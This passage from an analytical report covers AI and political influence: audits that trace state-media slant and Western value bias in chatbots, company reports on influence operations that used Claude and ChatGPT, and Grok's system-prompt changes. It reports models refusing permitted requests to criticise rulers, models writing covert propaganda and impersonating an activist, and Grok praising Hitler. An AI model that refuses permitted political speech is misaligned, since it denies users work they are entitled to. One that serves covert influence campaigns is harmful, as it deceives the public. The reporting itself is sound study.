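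Researchers sometimes use simulated people to fill such gaps. *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to simulate people of different nationalities reacting to populist news, and tested whether stating a person's nationality or writing the prompt in their language made the simulation more faithful. A campaign could use the same method to test tailored messages cheaply. The method would be least reliable for the audiences that models have the least information about, and a campaign could not detect the errors without asking real people.

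A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers would pick one proposal that makes sense in several countries and use the same model everywhere. In each country, they would randomly assign people to a translated argument, a tailored one or a neutral chat. By the same calculation as in the bridge-toll example, detecting a 3-point advantage for tailoring would take about 700 people per group in each country, or about 7,000 for the two persuasive groups across five countries.

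A company whose chatbot already operates in those countries could run a version of this test on its own users without recruiting participants. It could vary the system prompt for a random sample of them and compare their later messages. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn the result or even that the test had taken place.

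## Audits of what AI models say in different languages

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told a chatbot which side to argue. Audits examine what a chatbot says when nobody has told it to take a side. Audits so far suggest two ways a model can become biased without its developer intending it. Governments can influence a chatbot's answers in their own languages through the text they publish, and the values in mostly English training data can affect the advice a chatbot gives in other languages.

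### Chinese state media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents six studies of government influence on the models. Five concern China, where many newspapers print scripts that the government writes. These scripts have a distinctive wording that researchers can look for. The team collected 530,694 of these scripted articles and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

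In the first study, the researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for Chinese documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, and 12 times the number that matched Wikipedia articles in the same kind of search.

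The share of matching documents was much higher among those about politics, ranging from 3.3% to 24.0% depending on which leader or institution they named. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the rest were presumably copies, so a developer who blocked official sites would still train on most of the matching text.

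AI companies keep their training data secret, so the second study tested commercial models indirectly. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and asked it to continue them. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Models memorise only a small part of what they train on, so this is good evidence that the companies had not filtered the material out. The result doesn't show that the material affected the models' answers to political questions.

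To test how Chinese news in training data affects a model's answers, researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose original training had included very little Chinese. One copy received scripted news, another received unscripted news on similar subjects from state-controlled outlets, and a third received ordinary Chinese web text. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and an AI judge compared the answers with those of a copy without the extra training. After 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained copy gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time. The other kinds of text had a similar but smaller effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democracy.

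This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text and observed the result, so the causal argument depends heavily on it. The experiment may overstate the effect, because the model saw the scripted articles last, and more recent training text has more influence. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1, but they don't know how closely their method resembles commercial training.

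The extra training also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, followed by Japanese and then Korean. The number of text fragments each shares with the mainland's simplified script decreases in the same order.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If a model draws mainly on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, it should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages and translated the answers into the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer came from, then picked the answer in each pair that was more favourable to China's government. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not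 about China, the figure was 52.8%, about what chance would produce, so the Chinese answers were not simply more positive about everything.

The team then used AI judges to test more models. The judges rated the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. These percentages show how often that answer was more favourable, but not by how much, so a chatbot that criticised censorship at length in English and only slightly more briefly in Chinese could score close to 100%.

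The fifth study used real people's questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Half of the collection's Chinese-language political requests were for text for school essays or work, and 30% were for information or opinions. The researchers gave the models 822 of the collection's prompts about Xi or the Communist Party, and the answers were again more favourable in Chinese. The requests for school and work text suggest that slanted wording could reach teachers and colleagues who never used the chatbot.

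No audit can show whether any of this changes what readers believe, because only the judges read the answers. The persuasion experiments don't settle the question either, since their chatbots were trying to win an argument, and a slightly warmer description of a government may persuade much less. Readers' prior leanings also matter. A reader in Taipei who recognises an official phrase might react as Ukrainians opposed to Russia reacted to Russian television. But readers usually can't tell where a chatbot's wording came from, and Waight and colleagues worry that hiding the source could make state media more persuasive. An experiment could measure the effect on readers by randomly showing people either the Chinese or the English answer, translated into their own language where needed, and then asking what they think of the government.

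### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, from Turkmenistan to Norway, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. One country's media therefore probably supplied much of the political text in that language. The researchers asked four models 134 questions about each country, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to its government than the English answer. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the local language.

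Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, such as how much text they put online and how openly people criticise their leaders, and any of these could make local-language text more favourable to the government. The team ruled out some alternative explanations. The pattern appeared when they asked about the country itself but not when they asked about the United States or China, and it held when they used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language.

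The Chinese studies make a causal explanation more likely because they follow the process in one country. Official text is in a public training collection, and commercial models have probably learned from it. Training a model on this text makes its answers more favourable to the government, and commercial models give more favourable answers in Chinese. Scripted news also shifted the open model's answers more than other state-controlled news on similar subjects did, so the slant probably doesn't come only from Chinese writers thinking well of their government. The evidence is weaker for the other countries, since nobody has traced Turkmen official text into a commercial model in this way.

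The models in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so the team repeated the audits on newer ones. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability to the government in the local language, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Newer models also completed far more of the official phrases, but changes in method listed in *Memorization Evidence* may explain part of the increase. For example, only the newer models were told to continue the text without commenting on it.

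The new audits leave out every question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the English and Chinese comparison. In the 37-country comparison, *Cross-National Audit* reports a 33.6% refusal rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The refused questions may well be the most sensitive ones.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can mislead, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The judges preferred its Chinese answers about China only 59% of the time, because its English answers also praised China's political system. The team therefore compared different models in the same language, using a method that *Cross-Model Audit* describes, and found that V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

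None of this shows that governments meant to influence foreign chatbots. The researchers write in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, that they have no evidence of deliberate attempts in the past but see every reason to expect them in future.

### State media in smaller languages and in search results

The Chinese-language web is enormous, so official text makes up a small part of it. The share is often larger for smaller languages. For these languages, the dataset of 118 million articles from 136 countries that Li and colleagues released in October 2026 also shows how much of the state media comes from outlets that governments control. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

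| Language | Web pages from state media | Share of those pages from government-controlled outlets | Web pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The controlled category includes the American broadcaster Radio Free Asia, which had a Uyghur service, so the Uyghur figure may not measure Chinese government text alone. Several governments also publish in Arabic, and they often disagree.

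State outlets account for 0.2% of Chinese pages in this dataset, while Waight and colleagues' figure was 1.64%. The two teams searched different collections, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. About 12% of Waight and colleagues' matches were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. If other websites copy official text as often in other languages, the table understates how much official text models learn from.

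In Li and colleagues' test on 251 territorial disputes, reading a country's state media moved models' answers towards its claims. The researchers also varied the mix of articles that the models could read. Answers in different languages diverged more when the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in than when they came from all the countries claiming the territory. But access to every government's version tended to make the answers less accurate, judged against Wikipedia. Across all the settings, state media lowered accuracy in eight of 16 cases and raised it in two.

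This test resembles a chatbot's web search only loosely. The articles came from a fixed collection with no private newspapers, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are old. A real search would also find independent reporting, but paywalls and blocks on AI companies' programs often keep chatbots from opening it. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that chatbots frequently send users to state media instead. In a small test of ten false pro-China claims on 11 chatbots, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that Mandarin speakers were far more likely than English speakers to encounter the claims in the answers. It attributes the difference to the sources available in each language.

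### Refusing to criticise rulers

A model can also favour a government by refusing certain requests, which the newer audits by Waight and colleagues miss because they exclude refusals. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, measured refusals in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about freer countries. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

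The *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material, so a developer can avoid this difference in treatment.

The Board could not determine the cause, which might be training data, deliberate restrictions or the way developers teach models to be careful. Models that advised against protesting in restrictive countries often cited legal and physical danger instead of praising the government. That advice is sensible for a student in Bangkok, but it also means that a foreign law limits what the chatbot will write for an exile in Sydney.

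### Whose values?

Researchers audit a model's cultural values by giving it a questionnaire they also use with people and finding the country whose answers are closest to the model's. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an influential early audit that compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with national surveys. The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For 71% to 81% of countries, telling newer versions to answer as someone from that country brought their answers closer to its survey results, but some of the Western lean remained.

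*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) ran a similar test on eight models with a 24-question survey based on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Without any instruction, five of the models were closest to the United States. Two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were closest to Iran, which is a reason to doubt that the questionnaire measures a model's values very well. Cultural instructions improved the overall match for seven of the eight models, but the match remained poor for Japan and China and got worse for France. Every model, including one from the French company Mistral, was closer to real Americans than to real French people when playing a French person.

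*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), by Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, used the same kind of questionnaire and found less of a lean toward American values than a lack of variety. Ten older models, five American and five Chinese, played an average person from each of 20 countries, and their answers for all 20 were bunched near the middle of the scales. This makes a country with survey scores near the average, such as India, look well matched by accident. To correct for this, the researchers divided a country's distance from the average of all countries by the models' distance from that country. If a country is 20 points from the average and the models miss it by 10, its score is 2.

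The United States scored 1.99, and Germany came next with 1.13. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, meaning the models' impersonations of them were further from the real answers than the plain average of all countries was. The Chinese models matched the United States better than they matched China. If rival companies' models all give similar answers, comparing chatbots protects people less against a shared slant than competition would suggest.

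*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) questions the usual explanation that models absorb Western values from mostly English training data. All the models that gave usable answers leaned the same way on its ten-question English survey, including three Chinese models and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic. The paper therefore attributes the lean to the survey method. The warning is fair, but AceGPT's developers built it on an American model, Llama 2, and it may have kept that model's values.

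Questionnaires are also limited because direct questions about values often produce neutral answers. To avoid this, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned the questions into everyday dilemmas. They then adjusted the internal workings of three open models to move them towards particular cultures. Shifting one cultural value also shifted others, much as the values tend to go together in human surveys, so a developer may find it hard to correct one value without changing others.

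### Advice on marriage, parents and religion

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) tested the advice that people might receive from AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, leave a career for religious reasons or move abroad as the eldest child. The questions were written in seven languages for users from ten countries, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two AI judges scored the 840 answers from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first). The paper then compared each score with the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale.

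On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. For example, if advice to an Indian user on whether a woman should keep her career after marrying scored 3.9, it would be 1.82 above India's survey score of 2.08. The average gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. The models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese people say they are, possibly because of old stereotypes in the training data. The models' advice on whether to challenge a manager was more deferential than the surveys would predict.

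The comparison is rough because it sets an AI judge's score for a piece of advice against a nation's average answer to a survey question. For the arranged marriage dilemma, for instance, the survey question was about divorce. Germany's gap was 0.68 points, almost as large as India's, so either the models are more individualist than many Westerners or the two scales aren't comparable. The two judges also agreed only moderately. These problems explain the high figure for Nigeria less easily.

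Stating a country generally changed the advice more than writing in its language. For the same country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more family-minded and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each. Users may therefore get more local advice by mentioning where they live.

It isn't clear that advice should match the average views in a user's country. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she has to accept an arranged marriage may be asking because she disagrees with the people around her. There is also a worry about homogenisation, that societies' values will grow more alike because everyone consults similar models. Whether this happens depends on how people respond to the advice over years. Jeripity Venkata measured only the advice, and nobody knows how many users followed it.

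### Two dangers

A government that controls its press can slant AI models' answers in its own language, and sometimes in languages with a similar script. The slant concerns who should rule, so it benefits people who already hold power. American chatbots are not officially available in mainland China, so the slant in Chinese answers probably matters most to Chinese speakers elsewhere. In countries such as Vietnam, where the press is not free but people can use these chatbots, a pro-government slant could reach citizens when they look for an outside opinion.

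The values in a foreign developer's model could spread widely because they appear in answers to everyone. They mostly concern family, religion and personal freedom, and don't obviously help anyone win office. But if they made audiences' values more alike, a single controller trying to persuade those audiences would need to tailor messages less. No audit has tested this effect, which would matter most if a model's owner also changed the model deliberately.

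Reducing either government influence or American bias in a chatbot's answers can increase the other. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the differences between languages by translating every question behind the scenes. If the model then worked in English, a Vietnamese user would get less of the government's view and more of whatever the English answer contains. Using local surveys as the standard can bring in the government's view, because people in countries without a free press form some of their opinions from state media. Collecting more local text, which Sukiennik and colleagues recommend in order to represent other cultures better, can do the same. A developer who collected more Turkmen text to make a chatbot less American would be drawing on a web where state media supply at least 8.3% of the pages.

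## Reports of covert campaigns that used AI for many audiences

An influence operation is a deliberate, organised attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it, whereas the slant that the audits found may have been unintentional. Most of the evidence on how such operations use chatbots comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose staff can read what a suspicious user typed, ban the account and publish a report. These reports describe in detail how a small team can now write for many countries at once, but they contain almost no evidence on whether readers changed their minds.

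### How investigators rate reach

Both companies use the scale from *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020). Nimmo designed it while working for Graphika, a social media analysis firm, and now investigates influence operations for OpenAI. A breakout happens when people unconnected to an operation carry its message from where the operators planted it into a new community.

| Category | How far the message has spread |
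|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out |
| 3 | It breaks out on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The scale measures how far an operation spreads because Nimmo thinks outsiders can't measure changes in opinion while it is running. They rarely know what the operators wanted, they usually find the operation partway through, and many other things affect opinion at the same time.

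A high category doesn't guarantee a large effect. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring firearms. That puts the operation in Category Six, although only about 70 people turned up and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first considered the rallies a success but later called that judgement questionable.

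### Nine operations in one company's records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Their audiences were on six continents. The table gives Anthropic's own findings about who ran each operation.

| Audience | Who ran it, and for whom | Main uses of the model | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
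| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking media coordinator, for Politology, the influence arm of the Wagner mercenary group | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | 4 |
| United States, Brazil, France, DR Congo and others | LKM Company, a French advertising agency, for unidentified clients | Rewriting news for about 70 invented sites | 2 |
| Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, as a paid service | Software for targeting voters and running fake accounts | 2 |
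| Moldova, Latin America, Africa, viewers of RT | Four people supplying Russian state media | Writing and translating news | Not rated |
| Iran and several foreign publics | People working in or for three Iranian propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in six languages | 3 |
| Rural Bangladesh | One person favouring the Awami League, with no proven link to the party | Invented news in Bengali | 3 |
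| Iranians at home and abroad | At least four employees of media owned by an exiled opposition movement | Impersonating an activist, profiling people, posts | 2 |
| Kenya | One person who also promoted shops, sponsor unknown | Batches of 50 pro-government posts | 1 |
| UN officials, European politicians, social media users | One person whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, false reports, testimony, profiles | 3 |

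Some of these ratings may be too high. Nimmo's Category Three requires breakouts on several platforms. Anthropic gave that rating to the Bangladeshi operation but reported no evidence that its videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, which makes the operation Category Two by the original definition. The rating for the Emirati case is also based mainly on activity across several platforms.

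### One supplier, many audiences

The LKM network is the clearest example of one operator writing for many audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of roughly 127 articles for each of its invented sites. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. The network sometimes gave the same story opposite political slants for different audiences, and it added politics to stories that had none. About 70 matching accounts on X promoted the articles, and more than 250 fake commenters joined in.

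On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each region. The network carried 318 articles about Congo, most of them favourable to its government. Anthropic suspects that at least one client had a stake in the conflict, but it couldn't identify the client and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

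The arrangement resembles the Omega Team's channels, which appear to have separate owners and tell each faction what it wants to hear. The Omega Team had viewers, though, while most of the LKM articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic shut the account down before the network could build an audience.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an earlier case in which one operator ran over 100 invented personas on Facebook and X for paying clients with different political aims in several countries. According to The Hacker News (2025), at least four campaigns promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, energy security to Europeans, cultural identity to Iranians, and particular politicians in Kenya. Claude wrote comments in each persona's language and decided whether an account should like, share, answer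 or ignore a given post.

These fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no post went viral. Anthropic says the operator preferred moderate messages and long relationships to sudden popularity. The engagement figure is hard to interpret because it could count any stranger whose post a fake persona liked.

Businesses like these sell the means of reaching many cultures to anyone who pays, including clients with opposing aims. The supplier earns money, and each client gains a little covert influence. Poorer groups could lose out, but no one in these cases was steering all the audiences towards the same conclusion, which complicates the fear of a single controller.

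The Malaysian platform tailored its content more closely to its audiences. Its builders combined census figures with millions of voter records to find sensitivities about race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a news site called Malaysia Pulse, and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. The site also republished Russian and Chinese state media without naming the source, which is one way official text could enter a model's training data unlabelled.

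Anthropic does not name a paying customer. It found a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, but reports no evidence that the prime minister knew of it. The builders also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Their dashboard showed millions of views for one senior official's account, which Anthropic could not verify. Even if the figure is right, artificial views don't measure how many people were reached. Nobody tested whether messages written for a constituency worked better than generic ones.

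### Two networks probably based in China

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that OpenAI banned. OpenAI thinks the first belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, in short comments and comic strips posted beside links to genuine news stories. It also wrote in Chinese for Chinese people abroad and tried to harass dissidents.

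The second group criticised American tariffs and technological dominance in English, Italian and Japanese, and in traditional Chinese for readers in Taiwan. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI links them to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

OpenAI put this activity in Category One because most posts drew little or no response. OpenAI has an interest in the matter, since it needs data centres and was itself a target of the campaign. It acknowledges that the debate about electricity prices is legitimate and that the campaign doesn't seem to have shifted opinion. Still, a report like this could make it easier to dismiss real opponents of data centres as foreign agents.

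### Borrowing an audience

The operations that reached more people mostly used channels or institutions that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, the coordinator gave scripts to Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. Claude turned pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into copy that sounded like a local journalist's. It also drafted contracts requiring staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material every day.

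The people supplying Russian state media had similar help from established outlets. One produced fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the 2025 parliamentary election. The items Anthropic could match to published ones ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast. Anthropic doesn't know how much of the outlets' output passed through Claude.

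An operator that doesn't control a broadcaster can try to invent a respectable institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. Its website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles the site attributed to experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the site listed at least three current or former experts from her think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it. The institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

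ChatGPT wrote posts advertising the institute, but none of the articles on its site. Most of the posts got few views. The operators also worked with a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the bottom of Category Three.

Two cases that OpenAI published in October 2026 went further. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a Russian front called the Social Research Center, which hired researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know who employed them. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research. The same operators posed as education officials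 in Peru and asked schools to hold events that could be used to embarrass Ukraine. OpenAI confirmed that stories about the events appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one.

The operators also spread a fake recording of an employee of Bolivia's state water company warning of a plan to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to issue a denial, according to *OpenAI*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that relays reporting by NBC News. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first to receive that rating. If schools really held the events, as the operators told their superiors, Category Six might fit better, since it covers concrete action.

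In the second case, Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 articles. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI describing the outlets as small or medium-sized. The operators also wrote social media comments, which typically got single- or double-digit views, likes and replies, many from the operation's own accounts.

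### Why distribution is the bottleneck

That Iranian operation allows an unusually direct comparison between channels, because the same people wrote about the same war with help from the same chatbot. They reached Category Four through other people's publications and Category Two through their own accounts. The published articles still drew few comments, so publication gave the operators little more than a chance of an audience.

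OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably a main reason, though the posts were not identical, so their content may explain part of the gap. According to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*, OpenAI has also compared 30 operations since early 2024 and found that those that got into traditional media tended to reach larger audiences. This comparison is weaker because better-funded operators may have both better material and better contacts.

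A Russian news brand aimed at Africa had uneven results. OpenAI (2025) counted 172 followers on its main X account, while views of its TikTok videos ranged from 87 to 63,300. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the brand's YouTube videos or that the press had cited them.

As in the bridge-toll example, reach limits the effect on average opinion, and better writing can't make up for a very small audience. If 20,000 people in a country of 50 million voters read a message that moves them by 6 points, about as much as GPT-4o's messages did in the *Science* experiment, average opinion moves by about 0.0024 points. A message twice as persuasive would move it by about 0.0048 points, while showing the original message to 5 million people would move it by about 0.6.

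Covert campaigns could produce content in large volumes before chatbots could write it; the Internet Research Agency posted over 9 million tweets between 2014 and 2017. AI lets fewer people produce as much, in more languages, but fluent text doesn't help a new account that has no followers. Owners of a broadcaster, a popular feed or a widely used chatbot already have an audience, so the poor results of covert campaigns are weak evidence of what such owners could do.

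Operators can sometimes get past the bottleneck by buying fake engagement. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, tests social media platforms every year by buying such engagement for its own non-political posts, and found that the services selling it were still widely available. Fake likes don't persuade anyone directly, but they might lead a platform to show a post to real people, since X's algorithm favoured posts with many likes in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

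### Small audiences that the scale misses

A low category can also understate the influence of an operation that doesn't need a large audience. The Iranian exiles' operation used Claude to read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. Anthropic rated it Category Two, but private conversation was the more persuasive format in the experiments, and the contacts apparently thought they were talking to someone they knew.

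The Emirati campaign targeted even fewer people. Claude helped compile files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on journalists, and wrote testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council without mentioning the Emirates. Anthropic writes in its overview that someone delivered the testimony, but writes in the case study that it can't confirm whether any of it reached its intended audience. If it did, reaching a few dozen diplomats could matter more than getting a million views. Partly for this reason, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a new framework that covers conversations between people and AI and the slow process of joining a community.

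### What the companies can and cannot see

Anthropic and OpenAI often catch an operation while its operators are still planning it, which a social media company rarely can. They can't see what happens after the text leaves their products, so they rely on public posts, other companies and journalists to find out. Some findings have outside support. All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the Central African case, and Meta removed accounts linked to the Burke Institute after OpenAI shared information.

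These reports also tend to cover campaigns whose operators were careless. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT* that OpenAI learned of a Chinese campaign against dissidents because a law enforcement official used ChatGPT as a diary. Hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts appeared to be involved, and other tools produced much of the content. ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's incoming prime minister, but the official's later notes suggest that the operation went ahead without it. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report likewise named their institutions in their conversations with Claude.

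A discreet operator running an openly available model on their own computers would leave no such trail. OpenAI says the Chinese programme emphasised this kind of model. That may be why none of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported was based in China, although the same report includes several Chinese surveillance operations.

The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found, so they probably make typical misuse look more sophisticated than it is. Failing to detect the most careful operators makes it look less sophisticated. These biases may not cancel out, and nobody knows how many operations went undetected. In 2024 Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into a single OpenAI report.

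Operators' own records are no more reliable, since people who sell influence or have to justify a budget have an incentive to exaggerate. The Russians behind the Social Research Center asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could take credit for, and the Iranian group used a misleading calculation to measure its success on social media.

Ratings have risen over time. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The operation rated Category Five in 2026 depended on hired researchers, schools it had deceived and existing newspapers, and used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports, so AI does not explain its higher rating.

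The evidence that campaigns can produce content cheaply in many languages is much stronger, though the number of languages does not indicate quality. One Telegram channel in the Burke Institute campaign posed as an American outlet and promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The Social Research Center, by contrast, hired researchers in Latin America, who could contribute knowledge of the audience.

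None of these reports measures a change in opinion, though in a few cases researchers could try to. For example, a survey on both sides of the edge of Radio Lengo Songo's broadcast range, with the same checks that researchers applied to Russia's NTV, could show whether listeners think better of Russia than their neighbours do.

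## Owners and governments that control both AI models and media

Owning a popular chatbot, social media feed or television network gives someone an audience, but it is weak evidence that they have changed public opinion. The owner must also change what the audience hears, and the audience must believe it. Public records document well who owns what, but they are less complete on how owners have used their control and contain almost nothing on whether anyone's opinions changed.

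### Grok's changing instructions

Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, whose chatbot Grok replies publicly to users on X. In February 2025, Grok briefly withheld sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, it repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what users asked. Both times, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, according to The Decoder (2025).

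xAI said that whoever made the May change had got round its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the remedies it promised: publishing Grok's system prompts, tighter checks on employees who edit them, and a team to monitor its answers around the clock. These could stop a rogue employee, but not the owner.

The changes that followed in the summer were official. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, a claim several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By early July, xAI had instructed Grok to give politically incorrect answers and to assume that some media reports were biased. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes an experiment in which the Times put 41 questions from a political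 survey to Grok under each of its successive prompts. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 under the May prompt, but named the left under the July prompt.

By 11 July, updates to Grok's prompt had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to Times findings quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. These results are good evidence that the prompt caused the slant and that a prompt is an imprecise way for an owner to produce a consistent one.

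After xAI instructed Grok to be politically incorrect, the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, but restored it a week later. Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed Grok's rightward turn within days and traced it to the new prompt. This was easier than it would be with most chatbots, because Grok answers in public and xAI was publishing its prompts.

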